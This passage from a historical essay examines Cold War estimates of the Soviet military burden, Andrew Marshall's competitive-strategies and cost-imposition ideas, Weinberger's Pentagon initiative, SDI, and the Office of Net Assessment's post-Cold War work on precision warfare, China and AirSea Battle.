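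Marshall's office later paid for research by Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, on what he called the costs of the Soviet empire, such as aid to allied governments. When the CIA counted such costs in 1986, its estimate of the burden in the late 1970s and early 1980s was 16 to 18 percent. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the early 1980s, thought even this was too low. He later wrote that he had "believed instinctively" that the burden was between 25 and 40 percent. Marshall quoted him approvingly in a 2018 article with Abram Shulsky, a former Pentagon official, but Gates's instinct is weak evidence, even though he headed the office that produced the official estimate.

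### A smaller economy

National output, the denominator in the formula, was uncertain too. If military spending is 12 and output is estimated at 100, the burden is 12 percent. If true output is only 70, the same spending is a burden of about 17 percent.

There were good reasons to suspect that Soviet output was lower than it looked. Factory managers had to meet quotas, and Marshall and Shulsky describe glassmakers who met quotas set in square meters by making the glass thinner. More of it broke, but reported output rose. The CIA knew that Soviet statistics were inflated and compiled its own. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, reports that official Soviet figures for industrial growth in the late 1950s and early 1960s were about two percentage points a year higher than the CIA's. But the agency's analysts still had to start from Soviet data, and they had no firm basis for deciding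 how much to subtract.

In 1967 one of them, Gertrude Schroeder, went around Moscow dressed as a Soviet shopper while on a temporary assignment at the American embassy. She concluded that the CIA's comparisons greatly overstated how well off Soviet consumers were relative to Americans. Her finding suggested that the civilian economy was poorer than the CIA's tables implied, though it did not give her a new figure for Soviet output. The same doubt did not apply to the weapons, because analysts had counted most of them without relying on Soviet statistics.

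### What Soviet and Russian sources later showed

Soviet officials began to give higher figures near the end of the Cold War. In March 1989 the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, was still claiming that the military took 3 percent of national output, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At the end of May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, admitted to 9 percent, which was above the CIA's estimate from before 1976. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, its counterpart in the Pentagon, kept to their estimate of 15 to 17 percent.

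The Russian historian Irina Bystrova later concluded that the military-industrial complex accounted for about 25 percent of Soviet output in the 1980s and 75 percent of research and development. Long considers her estimate one of the most authoritative. It may not measure exactly what the CIA's did, because Soviet arms plants also made goods such as televisions and refrigerators. Still, Marshall was right that 6 to 8 percent was much too low, and the true figure may have been above the top of his 1975 range. Nobody has established the true figure, and better access to Soviet records might not be enough to do so, since a Soviet accountant would also have had trouble saying what a conscript or a tank really cost.

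### A determined rival or a tired one

After 1976 it was reasonable to conclude both that Soviet leaders were more determined than Washington had believed and that they would find it hard to continue, since they were giving up about twice as much as Washington had thought to maintain the same forces.

Gates leaned toward seeing Soviet military spending as a sign of determination when he compared the Soviet Union to Sparta. So did supporters of a larger American military budget, who pointed out that the Soviet Union was spending about 15 percent of its output on defense while the United States spent 6 percent. *The Reagan Defense Budget*, in which the conservative Heritage Foundation argued that even Reagan was asking for too little, stressed that Soviet spending had exceeded American spending by $440 billion between 1971 and 1981. It credited William T. Lee, a former CIA analyst, with pushing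 the agency to double its estimate. But the doubling was mostly a correction of ruble prices. It made Soviet arms factories look less efficient and didn't show that Soviet tanks were better or more numerous. Hildebrandt noted that Stansfield Turner, who became director of central intelligence in 1977, had warned that neither ruble nor dollar figures alone could show what the forces could do.

Other officials thought the Soviet Union was getting into economic trouble. In June 1977 William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, wrote that long-term economic problems might for the first time affect Soviet foreign policy. President Carter wrote beside the passage that this "may be most important of all." In October 1981 the CIA told President Reagan that Soviet leaders could not keep increasing military spending at the old rate while investing enough and raising living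 standards. Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, suggested in 1982 that denying Moscow Western credit and technology would increase the pressure to move resources out of arms production.

A government can be both determined and close to exhaustion, so both readings can be true, but they point to different policies. Someone impressed by Soviet determination would probably want more American weapons soon, while someone who expected the Soviet Union to tire could recommend waiting, negotiating, or looking for ways to make the rivalry cost it more. By 1983, an outside panel that reviewed the CIA's methods thought one of the main problems with the estimates was how badly people misunderstood and politicized them.

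### When something would give

The estimates remained uncertain even after years of work. In 1982 Vladimir Treml, an economist on the panel, suggested searching Eastern European libraries for data that Soviet censors had removed from official publications. The CIA had few economists who could read the languages, and outside scholars were reluctant to work with the agency. The head of its Soviet office believed there must be something useful to find and promised to keep looking.

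Even with a correct figure, no one could have predicted from it when Soviet policy would change, because no known percentage forces a government to stop. The United States spent more than a third of its output on the military near the end of the Second World War, although it did not have to keep that up for decades. Marshall argued that what mattered was how Soviet leaders perceived the burden, and that it could feel heavier even while it shrank if they badly wanted to buy something else. He also pointed out that a cost to one official could be a benefit to another. A minister in charge of tank factories, for example, would not have seen tanks as a burden.

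Evidence about these perceptions was thin. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* calls them "elusive" and reports that members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, rarely discussed the subject. When they did, they called defense a burden but said they would meet its needs for as long as necessary.

American analysts were slow to notice changes that had already happened. In 1978 the CIA expected Soviet military spending to keep growing by about 4 to 5 percent a year over the long run, and saw no sign that economic problems were causing major changes in defense policy. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency later agreed that growth had slowed in 1974, to about 2 percent a year. The burden on the economy kept rising because the economy was growing even more slowly. Gates suggested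 that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s might have thought they were buying enough weapons, in which case the slowdown had little to do with the burden.

Turner told Congress in 1979 that slow growth could squeeze Soviet resources "to the point where something has to give." In 1991 he wrote that neither he nor the CIA's analysts had ever concluded that something had to give. Marshall and Shulsky accept his later account because they think the CIA's numbers never conveyed a sense of crisis. The historian Marc Trachtenberg prefers the 1979 testimony, arguing that the CIA and academic economists had known for years that the Soviet economy was in serious trouble. Both views fit the record fairly well. Officials knew that the Soviet Union was struggling, but nobody could tell them whether it would cut its forces, reform its economy or keep getting poorer.

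Gorbachev announced in 1989 that he would cut Soviet military spending by 14.2 percent. The American agencies estimated that it had grown by 3 percent the year before, about as fast as usual.

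## Competitive strategies and making the rival pay to respond

American officials who thought the Soviet Union was struggling to pay for its forces could wait for it to weaken or try to make the rivalry more expensive for it. Marshall had argued for the second course in April 1972 in *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, a classified RAND report for the US Air Force. The report's summary assumes that the rivalry would continue whatever the arms control talks of the time achieved, but Marshall thought the United States could influence what the two sides competed in.

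Marshall thought American planners had picked up bad habits while their country was far ahead. He believed they spent freely on precautions against unlikely developments, which left less money for likelier dangers. He directly criticized this worst-case planning and wanted planners to use Bayesian statistics to weigh each danger by its probability, so that their plans would be prudent without being excessively cautious. He also wanted to spend some of the savings on making Soviet problems worse.

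Planners needed to ask where the United States was ahead, what the Soviets found difficult, and how to move the rivalry into areas that met both conditions. They also needed to decide where to let the Soviets lead, because the United States could no longer afford to be first in every important technology. Marshall thought the United States could probably force the Soviet Union to spend more in some areas, leaving less for weapons that threatened Americans more. Strategists now call this cost imposition, which means acting so that the rival spends more on its response than the action cost, or spends on less threatening things.

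The report was also useful to its customer, the Air Force. One benefit RAND promised was help in answering critics who opposed new weapons because they might destabilize the arms race. An officer who wanted a new bomber would have welcomed that help even if the bomber imposed no costs on the Soviet Union.

### Borrowing from business

Marshall took much of this thinking from the study of companies. Balzer describes trips that Marshall and Schlesinger made to Harvard Business School in the mid-1960s to exchange ideas with management experts. In *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, a review for the Pentagon, Andre (1990) reports that the school's work on business strategy strongly influenced the 1972 report. A sensible company looks for a market in which its own skills matter and its rival's habits get in the way, rather than copying every product the rival sells. In *Long-term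 military competition, past, present, and future*, Shishko (1979) described this "business policy approach" as one of two schools of thought about the military rivalry, the other being an adaptation of more traditional economics.

The comparison with business is limited because military rivals may spend decades preparing for a war that never comes, without sales to show them whether their strategy is working. A nuclear power would also still have its missiles after going bankrupt, whereas a company would close.

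In 1976 Marshall developed the idea further in a paper with James Roche, a naval officer on his staff who later became Secretary of the Air Force. According to *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* (2011), by the business strategy professor Richard Rumelt, Marshall and Roche recommended technologies that the Soviet Union would find expensive to counter and whose counters would not add to its offensive power, such as quieter submarines and more accurate missiles. Marshall complained to Rumelt that the Pentagon had justified its spending as an answer to Soviet strengths and had paid little attention to Soviet weaknesses. He said the United States had a plan for fighting a nuclear war but none for competing over the long term.

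### Planning several moves ahead

A planner using this approach looks for a weakness in the rival that is likely to last 15 or 20 years and tries to match it with a lasting strength on his own side. Many weaknesses are useless because the planner's side has no good way to exploit them. The planner then predicts how the rival will respond and works out what to do next. Andre reports that Pentagon planners considered three moves the minimum: an American action, a Soviet response and an American answer.

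Advocates of competitive strategies preferred actions that would tempt Soviet leaders to do what they were already inclined to do, because such responses were easier to predict. They also assumed that every advantage was temporary, so timing mattered. The United States might reveal a new weapon when the Soviet Union would find it hardest to respond, or introduce several at once so that the Soviets could not respond to them all. In some areas, the best choice might be not to compete.

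Planners usually thought through only the first move well, because it was closest to the present and they had decent information about it. Possible Soviet responses were much harder to work out, and the American answer to each was harder still. Andre also found that most of the Pentagon's combat models were suited only to the first move.

### Bombers against air defenses

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's first Secretary of Defense, cited American bombers as an example of a competitive strategy that had worked. The Soviet weakness was a huge territory and a deep fear of air attack. Balzer writes that German raids on Moscow left a lasting impression on Soviet leaders, who until the early 1960s spent more on air defenses than on strategic offensive forces. The American strength was long experience with bombers and electronics. A planner could predict that the Soviet Union would respond to new bombers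 by buying more radars, interceptors and missiles, because a separate Soviet military service existed to operate them.

The next move was to make those purchases obsolete. In 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane flying at about 70,000 feet, which showed that altitude no longer protected an aircraft. American bomber crews increasingly trained to fly in low instead, where the curve of the earth would hide them. A radar's greatest possible range against an aircraft, in kilometers, is roughly

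range = 4.12 × (√aircraft altitude + √antenna height)

with both heights in meters. A radar with its antenna 10 meters up can detect a bomber at 10,000 meters from about 425 kilometers away, but it cannot detect one at 100 meters until the bomber is within about 54 kilometers. Twelve such radars could watch a 10,000-kilometer border for high-flying bombers. Watching it for low-flying ones would take 93. To cover the whole interior of a country, the Soviet Union would have needed about 60 times as many radars as before.

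This simple geometry leaves out hills, which make the defender's job harder, and airborne radars, which make it much easier. Soviet designers eventually put radars on aircraft and built interceptors that could find targets below them. By then the United States was putting long-range cruise missiles on its bombers, so one bomber could present the defenders with a dozen or more small targets.

The costs of this contest are hard to estimate. Balzer estimates that air defense took 15 percent of Soviet military spending in the 1960s. An American estimate from February 1976, in the Ford Library, values all the resources going to Soviet defense at $107 billion in 1965 and $144 billion in 1975, in 1977 dollars. Fifteen percent of the 1965 figure is about $16 billion. The Reagan administration said in 1981 that 100 new B-1B bombers would cost $20.5 billion, or about $15 billion in 1977 dollars. On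 these figures, one year of Soviet air defense in the 1960s cost slightly more than the 100 B-1Bs.

This comparison makes the strategy look like a better bargain than it was. The price of the B-1B excludes crews, fuel, bases and the tanker aircraft that refuel bombers in flight, and the United States was still operating hundreds of older B-52s. The Soviet figure is in dollar prices, which exaggerate the cost of conscripts. The two figures are also almost 20 years apart.

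### The cost-exchange ratio

Even perfect accounts of both sides' spending would not be enough to judge the strategy. Suppose the United States spends 20 on bombers and the Soviet Union spends 60 on air defenses. The ratio appears to be 3 to 1 in America's favor. But if the Soviet Union would have spent 50 on air defenses anyway, the bombers caused only 10 of its spending. The United States has then paid 20 to make its rival spend 10, a ratio of 0.5. The proper formula is

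cost-exchange ratio = (rival's spending with the action − rival's spending without it) / (own spending with the action − own spending without it)

The denominator should likewise include only the extra spending due to the strategy. The United States also wanted bombers to deter an attack, and it could call them back after takeoff. If it would have spent 15 of the 20 on bombers anyway, the strategy's extra cost was 5 and the ratio is 10 to 5, or 2. The same spending therefore gives a ratio of 3, 0.5 or 2, depending on what each government would otherwise have done.

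The relative size of the two economies also matters. If the rival's economy is half as large, spending 10 takes the same share of its output as spending 20 takes from the larger economy. If the aim is to increase the rival's burden, a ratio of 0.5 is therefore the break-even point, although the larger economy spends twice as much money.

If the American bomber force cost $5 billion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the Soviet Union was spending $16 billion a year on air defense, the bombers would break even in money by causing 31 percent of the Soviet spending. They would break even in burden by causing about 16 percent.

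Nobody has established the real percentage. Some evidence suggests that American aircraft influenced what the Soviet Union bought. In the 1950s the United States began developing the B-70, a bomber meant to fly at three times the speed of sound. Soviet designers started work on a very fast interceptor, the MiG-25, partly to catch it. The United States canceled the B-70 as a bomber and built only two experimental aircraft, while the Soviet Union built more than 1,000 MiG-25s. This outcome looks very favorable to the United States, but nobody in Washington had planned it. Many of the MiG-25s were also reconnaissance aircraft, and the Soviet Union would have needed a new interceptor anyway.

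There is at least as much evidence that the Soviet Union would have spent heavily whatever the Americans did. McNamara, who considered Soviet air defense "the greatest single military error in the world," cut back American strategic forces, hoping Moscow would do the same. According to Balzer, this did nothing to ease the Soviet leaders' anxiety, and they continued to spend heavily on air defense. They also had to consider British bombers and NATO's many shorter-range aircraft. Total Soviet military spending did not respond much to American spending either. American defense spending fell 35 percent after inflation between 1969 and 1975, according to a Defense Department paper published by the State Department, while Soviet spending kept rising.

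Cost imposition only works if the rival reacts, but Balzer uses the Soviet buildup to argue against McNamara's belief that each side reacts to the other. He quotes a Russian official who blamed the growth of the missile force on "a kind of internal arms race" among Soviet weapons makers. Marshall's answer was to look for actions that fit the rival's existing habits. A new American bomber would have given Soviet air defense commanders a good argument in their next budget dispute, even if their government did not respond to most American moves. This is plausible, but it makes the cost ratio harder to estimate, because a rival inclined to buy air defenses is more predictable but also more likely to have bought them anyway.

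In 1988, Marshall said that the past cases he knew of had involved "little detailed analysis." Officials had thought the benefits were almost self-evident and had perhaps made some rough estimates of the cost exchange.

Sometimes secrecy prevented outsiders from making even a rough estimate. In 1985 General Lawrence Skantze, who ran weapons development for the Air Force, opposed a proposal in Congress to publish the total cost of the new stealth bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces* quotes him as saying that stealth gave the United States its "highest technical leverage" against larger Soviet forces. He may have been right, but leverage depends on cost, and Congress could not publicly debate whether stealth was worth the money while the total was secret. The aircraft, later called the B-2, first flew in July 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved before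 it had to pay for a response. The Air Force eventually got 21 of the bombers for about $45 billion.

### Weinberger's initiative

In February 1986 Weinberger announced that competitive strategies would be a major theme of his department for the rest of Reagan's presidency. He was acting largely on the advice of Graham Allison, a Harvard dean who had worked with Marshall at RAND. Weinberger wanted the whole department to think this way. When his staff asked for examples of programs that supported competitive strategies, one military service replied that its entire current budget plan was a competitive strategy.

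The department started work in earnest in May 1987. Weinberger chaired a council of its most senior civilians and officers, which met six times in 16 months. A steering group under Allison and Dennis Kloske, an adviser to the deputy secretary, chose subjects and supervised the work. The heads of the defense intelligence agencies formed their own committee, and one of them said that, as far as he knew, they had never met as a group to discuss a major security issue. A colonel, three other officers and a civilian assistant ran the initiative day to day in a former conference room on the ground floor of the Pentagon.

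The first task force had 15 members and 90 days to find Soviet weaknesses in a conventional war centered on Europe. They started with more than 100 possible vulnerabilities, reduced them to 38, and found only 19 were of direct military interest to the department. These became four proposals. One was to attack Soviet airfields with unmanned aircraft first, to ground as many Soviet planes as possible without risking pilots. The others were to use sensors and long-range missiles against Soviet forces before they reached the front, to disrupt Soviet commanders' plans and communications, and to threaten the Soviet Union with a long war in several parts of the world.

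The military services were more willing to support the idea in theory than to change their budgets for it. The task force favored unmanned aircraft, mines and smart munitions and said little about manned aircraft, which were among the services' traditional priorities. Weinberger and his successor, Frank Carlucci, had both said they wanted the results to influence spending. Andre reports a widespread suspicion that senior officers were encouraging "paralysis by analysis" by asking for one study after another so that the secretary would never act.

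A committee tested the initiative's proposals in war games, but it had no time to run its simulations repeatedly and did not compare the proposals with other uses of the same money. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, concluded that the simulations had not clearly validated the strategies. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reviewed the costs in 1989 and seriously doubted that the country could afford the weapons or produce enough of them. The initiative was meant to make the Soviet Union waste money, but its first proposals were reviewed for more than a year before anyone seriously examined what they would cost the United States.

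Andre also lists Soviet goals and strategies among the subjects the planners gave the least attention, even though their method depended on predicting what the Soviets would do. The intelligence agencies were good at listing Soviet weaknesses but, despite repeated requests, never produced a paper on how the Soviet Union might change over the long term, which was a serious omission in the late 1980s.

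In November 1988 the deputy secretary, William Taft, sent the steering group's chairman a memorandum that barred the group from including secret weapons programs in its analysis and set other policies for its work. Andre thinks these policies together effectively derailed the initiative. A second task force finished its work that winter but never got to brief the council. In March 1989 Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive who led an outside panel on the subject, wrote to the new secretary, Richard Cheney, to warn that the effort was at a critical point. Cheney's staff apparently never gave him the letter. By 1990 the office consisted of one officer. The council had never recommended a decision directly related to the long-term rivalry with the Soviet Union, and no secretary had made one.

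Andre was a contractor working for that office, so he probably sympathized with it in its quarrel with the Joint Staff. He calls the initiative a qualified success, partly because it alarmed Moscow. Soviet newspapers and journals published scores of articles about it, and he suggests that it may have had more effect there than in the United States. But publishing an angry article in *Pravda* cost the Soviet Union almost nothing, so to show that the initiative imposed costs, he would need evidence that Soviet planners moved money because of it.

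### Star Wars and the Maritime Strategy

The Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, was Reagan's program to develop defenses against ballistic missiles. His supporters often describe it as a competitive strategy because it relied on electronics and computers, in which the Soviet Union was far behind. But the Soviet Union could respond by adding warheads and decoys to its missiles instead of building a similar system, and adding them might be much cheaper than shooting them down.

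In 1985 Paul Nitze, by then an arms control adviser to Reagan, said that any defense must be "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that the United States could add to it more cheaply than the Soviet Union could add the forces needed to overcome it. If intercepting one more warhead costs $30 million and building one costs $10 million, the defender has to spend three times as much as the attacker. The United States spent roughly $30 billion on the program over the following decade without deploying a system that could be judged by Nitze's standard.

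Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) uses Soviet documents to examine the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative. Podvig found that Soviet leaders took the program seriously at first but soon identified ways to avoid a technological race, concentrating on better missiles and antisatellite weapons instead of trying to match the American effort. He also concluded that the program made arms control harder. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed enormous cuts in nuclear weapons but failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine the program to the laboratory. If Podvig is right, the program was a poor way to make the Soviet Union spend money, and it encouraged some of the weapons the United States most wanted to limit.

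The Maritime Strategy, which the US Navy published in 1986, called for sending carriers and submarines toward Soviet home waters early in a war. American submarines would hunt Soviet ones, including those carrying nuclear missiles. The Navy expected this to keep much of the Soviet fleet near home protecting its missile submarines, leaving fewer ships to attack Atlantic convoys. But the Soviet Union had already begun keeping missile submarines in defended areas in the 1970s, when it acquired missiles that could reach America from there. The American plan may have reinforced this choice but cannot have caused it.

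The military services disagreed about the task force's fourth proposal, which was to threaten the Soviet Union in several regions at once. The Secretary of the Navy ranked it first among the four, while the Army and Air Force secretaries judged it infeasible. The intelligence committee assessed nine Soviet vulnerabilities that the proposal was meant to exploit and found one valid, five valid only under certain conditions, and three invalid.

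### Whether this helped end the Cold War

Advocates can point to some Soviet testimony. Leslie Gelb, a New York Times columnist, wrote in 1992 that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, had told him in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American weapons for a generation or two. Ogarkov blamed a lack of computers and thought only an economic revolution could provide them. If other Soviet leaders agreed, American technology may have helped persuade them that they needed reform. But Ogarkov was campaigning for more spending on advanced weapons, so he had a reason to stress how far behind his country was.

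The bomber strategy's direct cost to the Soviet Union was probably too small to affect its economy much. If the military took 15 percent of Soviet output and air defense took 15 percent of that, air defense cost about 2.3 percent of output. If American bombers caused a third of that spending, which is a high estimate given the evidence, they cost about 0.75 percent of output each year. By the CIA's estimates, Soviet growth fell from about 5 percent a year in the late 1960s to about 2 percent in the late 1970s. An economy that grows at 2 percent for ten years ends up about 25 percent smaller than one that grows at 5 percent.

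The calculation may somewhat understate the strategy's effect, because military spending took many of the best engineers and machines and so helped slow growth. But most of the slowdown had other causes, such as bad management, poor incentives and a shrinking supply of new workers. In 1986 the price of oil, the Soviet Union's main export, also fell by about half. American estimates show Soviet military spending growing at its usual slow pace, with no surge in response to Reagan's buildup. Competitive strategies may still have changed what the Soviet Union bought, but they do not seem to have bankrupted it by making it buy a great deal more.

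Gorbachev also had a choice about how to respond to economic trouble. Another leader might have cut living standards further and kept the army, as North Korea has done for decades. Gorbachev instead reduced his forces, loosened political control and let the governments of Eastern Europe fall. Military pressure probably made some of these choices more attractive, but his own beliefs and the failures of the Soviet system explain more of what happened.

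### Which costs are safe to impose

The most reassuring argument for cost imposition was that money the Soviets spent on radars in Siberia was generally not spent on missiles aimed at the United States. Weinberger's planners made this argument explicitly. Andre reports that they hoped to move the rivalry into more stable areas, for example by getting the Soviets to concentrate on defense at the expense of their offensive forces. The 1972 report also listed maintaining stability and reducing the risk of accidental war among likely American goals.

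Even air defenses carried some danger. The United States sped up its Poseidon missile partly because a Soviet air defense network looked as if it might stop missiles, so Soviet spending on defense led to more American spending on offense. Nervous air defenders can also make mistakes. The Soviet pilot who shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing all 269 people aboard, belonged to the air defense service that American bombers and reconnaissance flights had helped keep on edge.

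Pressure on a rival's ability to retaliate is much more dangerous. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and believes it needs two of them to deter a nuclear attack. If it loses one a day in a conventional war, it will be down to two after eight days. Its leaders may consider using their missiles well before then, even if their opponent has no plan to attack with nuclear weapons. Barry Posen warned in the 1980s that American naval operations against Soviet missile submarines could start a nuclear war this way. The Navy's supporters replied that the threat to the submarines would make Soviet leaders less likely to start a war and more willing to end one. Both effects were possible, but the second depended on Soviet leaders staying calm while they lost their submarines.

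The more accurate missiles that Marshall and Roche recommended raise the same problem. The missiles met their conditions, since the Soviet Union would have to spend heavily to protect its silos and the protection would not threaten anyone. But former Soviet officials told Hines that accurate American missiles were one reason they had expected a first strike. A strategy can therefore have a favorable cost-exchange ratio and still make a crisis more dangerous, because the ratio does not include the chance of war.

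Advocates reply that the rivalry exists whether or not American officials plan for it. In *Forging the Tools of 21st Century Great Power Competition*, Mahnken (2020) recalls that earlier administrations were reluctant to speak of competing with China for fear of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but observes that officials in both parties now accept the competition as a fact. Mahnken, who once worked in Marshall's office, thinks the United States lost ground while it concentrated on terrorism and its rivals prepared to fight it. He has a point that ignoring a rival does not make it friendly, and the Soviet Union did keep building missiles after McNamara stopped. But the existence of a rivalry does not settle which of the rival's forces it is wise to threaten, and a government could accept everything Mahnken writes about competition and still decide not to threaten missile submarines.

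Pressure on retaliatory forces can also have a good result if the rival has time to adapt. From 1985 the Soviet Union deployed intercontinental missiles on trucks that could hide in forests, making them harder to destroy than missiles in silos. Leaders who trusted these missiles to survive had less reason to fire early. Soviet engineers had also worked on Dead Hand, the automatic launch system. Both programs responded to the fear of an American first strike, and an American planner in the 1970s could not have known which of them American weapons would encourage.

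## The Office of Net Assessment after the Cold War

The Soviet Union, the rival Marshall's office had studied for 18 years, dissolved in December 1991. Anyone counting forces then would have found little for the United States to fear. Marshall stayed for another 23 years, and critics came to suspect that his office was looking for new threats to replace the old one.

### The military-technical revolution

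The office's best-known idea from this period came from Soviet officers. In the late 1970s the United States began testing Assault Breaker, a system meant to find tanks far behind the front with airborne radar and destroy them with missiles that released homing bomblets. Soviet theorists called such a combination a "reconnaissance-strike complex." In 1984 Marshal Ogarkov said the new conventional weapons were approaching nuclear ones in effectiveness. He and other theorists believed a "military-technical revolution" was under way and that the Americans were ahead in it.

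The United States never fielded Assault Breaker as designed, although parts of it led to later radar aircraft and missiles. Soviet planners may therefore have been judging test programs by what they promised, which is a form of worst-case assessment. Marshall took the Soviet idea seriously anyway. He later preferred the name "revolution in military affairs" because the Soviet term overemphasized technology. In *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014), the Notre Dame political scientist Michael Desch repeats a less kind explanation from a retired senior officer, who told him that people in the Pentagon joked that the new name hid the idea's Soviet origins.

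Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, then an Army officer on his staff, to test the Soviet claim. Krepinevich finished *The Military-Technical Revolution: A Preliminary Assessment* in 1992 and thought the Soviets were broadly right. He argued that a revolution needs new technology, new ways of fighting that use it, and military organizations that change to suit them. France had plenty of good tanks in 1940, but Germany had worked out how to combine tanks with radios and aircraft. By this reasoning, the American victory over Iraq in 1991 was an early glimpse of a new kind of war, and the United States could still fall behind.

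The office's first major assessment after the Cold War was more worrying than a count of forces would have been. Krepinevich warned that other countries could eventually acquire the new weapons, and that a military that had just won easily might see no reason to change. This was not worst-case assessment, because he did not claim that any rival already had the weapons.

### How the predictions fared

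Krepinevich was right about the spread of precision weapons among American forces. Guided weapons made up about 8 percent of the bombs and missiles that American and allied aircraft used against Iraq in 1991, and about two-thirds of those used in the 2003 invasion.

He also expected other countries to use long-range missiles against the ports, airfields and large ships on which American forces depend. China has since built a large force of such missiles, including ballistic missiles meant to hit moving ships. Such a force can be hard to defend against because a large attack can use up the defender's interceptors. Suppose an air base has 60 interceptors, fires two at each incoming missile, and stops 90 percent of the missiles it engages. If an attacker fires 30 missiles, about three get through. If the attacker fires 60, the base runs out of interceptors halfway through the attack and about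 33 get through, eleven times as many.

This change came slowly. Watts, the former Marshall staff member who criticized weighted force scores, noted about 20 years after the assessment that few countries had yet built anything like the American system of sensors, networks and guided weapons. Desch regards China's missiles as the sort of asymmetric response that weaker countries have always made to stronger ones, not as an example of the mature revolution Marshall had in mind. He may be right, but the distinction probably matters little to American commanders, whose airfields the missiles could damage either way.

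Experience has given less support to the larger hope that better sensors and weapons would make wars quick and decisive. Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military operations, studied a battle in Afghanistan in March 2002 in which American forces concentrated their surveillance on an area about ten kilometers square. The surveillance found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions there before ground troops ran into them. In Ukraine, both armies have been able to hit what they can see within minutes, yet the front hardly moved for long periods.

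Desch also links Marshall's faith in the revolution to Donald Rumsfeld's enthusiasm for high-tech warfare, and through it to the failed occupation of Iraq. This link is weak, because a government can misjudge how many soldiers it needs to control a country without Marshall's influence, and Krepinevich and Watts say in their biography, *The Last Warrior*, that Marshall had doubts about the plans for that war. But it is fair to blame advocates of the revolution for leaving its effects vague. In 1999, after almost 20 years of studying the subject, Marshall admitted that the Pentagon had no analytic framework for judging the effects of information warfare and no adequate models of it.

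### Early attention to China

Marshall was thinking about China before the Soviet Union fell. In January 1988 a commission led by Fred Iklé, a Pentagon official, and Albert Wohlstetter published *Discriminate Deterrence*, a report on American strategy for the next 20 years. Marshall and Charles Wolf of RAND led the working group on what the world would look like. The commission assumed that the Soviet Union would still exist. It also thought China might have the world's second or third largest economy by 2010, and China did overtake Japan for second place that year.

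The commission criticized planners for concentrating on two extreme cases, a massive attack on Western Europe and an all-out nuclear strike. It wanted them to prepare for smaller, more likely wars. Marshall had made much the same complaint about worst-case planning in 1972. The criticism did not lead the commission to recommend a smaller military.

In the 1990s the office paid for research on how Chinese officers saw the military balance. Michael Pillsbury, a China specialist and longtime consultant to the office, collected and translated their writings. His 2012 article *The Sixteen Fears* listed dangers that worried Chinese strategists, such as a blockade, attacks on pipelines and internal unrest. Like the research on Soviet fears that Schlesinger had requested, the list could help American officials either reassure a rival or pressure it.

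*Asia 2025* came out of a summer study that the office organized in Newport, Rhode Island, in 1999. Thomas Ricks reported in The Washington Post in 2000 that it concluded a stable and powerful China would constantly challenge the existing order in East Asia, and that a weak and unstable China could be dangerous too, because its leaders might try to shore up their power with military adventures abroad.

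Each of these predictions is plausible, but together they make it hard for any news from China to be reassuring, because strong economic growth would support the first and a recession would support the second. Team B's reasoning about Soviet submarine detection had the same flaw. The two predictions also leave out the possibility of a strong China that is mostly satisfied with its position, so an analyst who started from them would have no reason to look for evidence of it.

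The first prediction has held up fairly well. China had no aircraft carriers in 1999 and now has three, and since 2013 it has built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea. It has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

### AirSea Battle

AirSea Battle, a concept for attacking China's radars and then its other forces, combined the office's interests in precision weapons and China. Marshall's office sponsored war games and research that contributed to the idea. In 2010 Krepinevich's think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, published a detailed version.

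That version starts from the missile threat to American bases that Krepinevich had foreseen in 1992. It calls for American forces to survive the first attack, blind China's sensors, destroy many of its missile launchers and then fight a long war at a distance. Krepinevich and his coauthors presented this as a way to preserve peace by convincing Chinese leaders that they could not win quickly, and denied that they wanted to contain China. They assumed that China would start the war, that both countries' home territory would be open to attack, and that nuclear deterrence would hold.

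The last assumption matters most because China's Rocket Force operates both nuclear and conventional missiles. Chinese leaders under attack might not be able to tell whether the United States was trying to destroy only the conventional ones. They might then use nuclear weapons for fear of losing them, which is the danger Posen saw in American plans to hunt Soviet missile submarines. A planner can reasonably set the nuclear question aside to study the conventional war, but the study can't then show that the plan is safe.

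A Marine Corps assessment, reported in The Washington Post in 2012, called AirSea Battle "preposterously expensive" to build in peacetime. The Marines had their own budget to protect, and the concept relied mostly on the Navy and Air Force. Fan Gaoyue, a Chinese colonel, warned that if the United States developed the concept, his army would have to develop a way to counter it. In 2015 the Pentagon dropped the name and folded it into a broader concept for operating in contested areas.

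### Foresight or threat inflation

In CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), Krepinevich recalls that few people in 1990s Washington saw China as a future threat. Most expected it to become a "responsible stakeholder" as it joined the world economy. He credits the office with seeing that Chinese leaders wanted the means to overturn the American-led order. Thomas Mahnken has also defended the office and objected when the Pentagon closed it.

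The forecast was good, but less unusual than Krepinevich suggests. Desch points out that many other strategists reached the same conclusion independently. The journalists Richard Bernstein and Ross Munro published a popular book, *The Coming Conflict with China*, in 1997. An office that warned about many possible dangers would also have been right about some of them, so its successes are weak evidence of its skill unless its failures are counted too.

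Another possibility is that American preparations helped make the forecast come true, though the timing suggests that the office itself had little to do with this. China rewrote its military strategy in 1993 after watching the Gulf War, and it worked harder on ways to keep American ships away after the United States sent two carrier groups toward Taiwan in 1996. *Asia 2025*, the study from Newport, came after both. American power probably influenced China's buildup, as did China's growing wealth and its claim to Taiwan.

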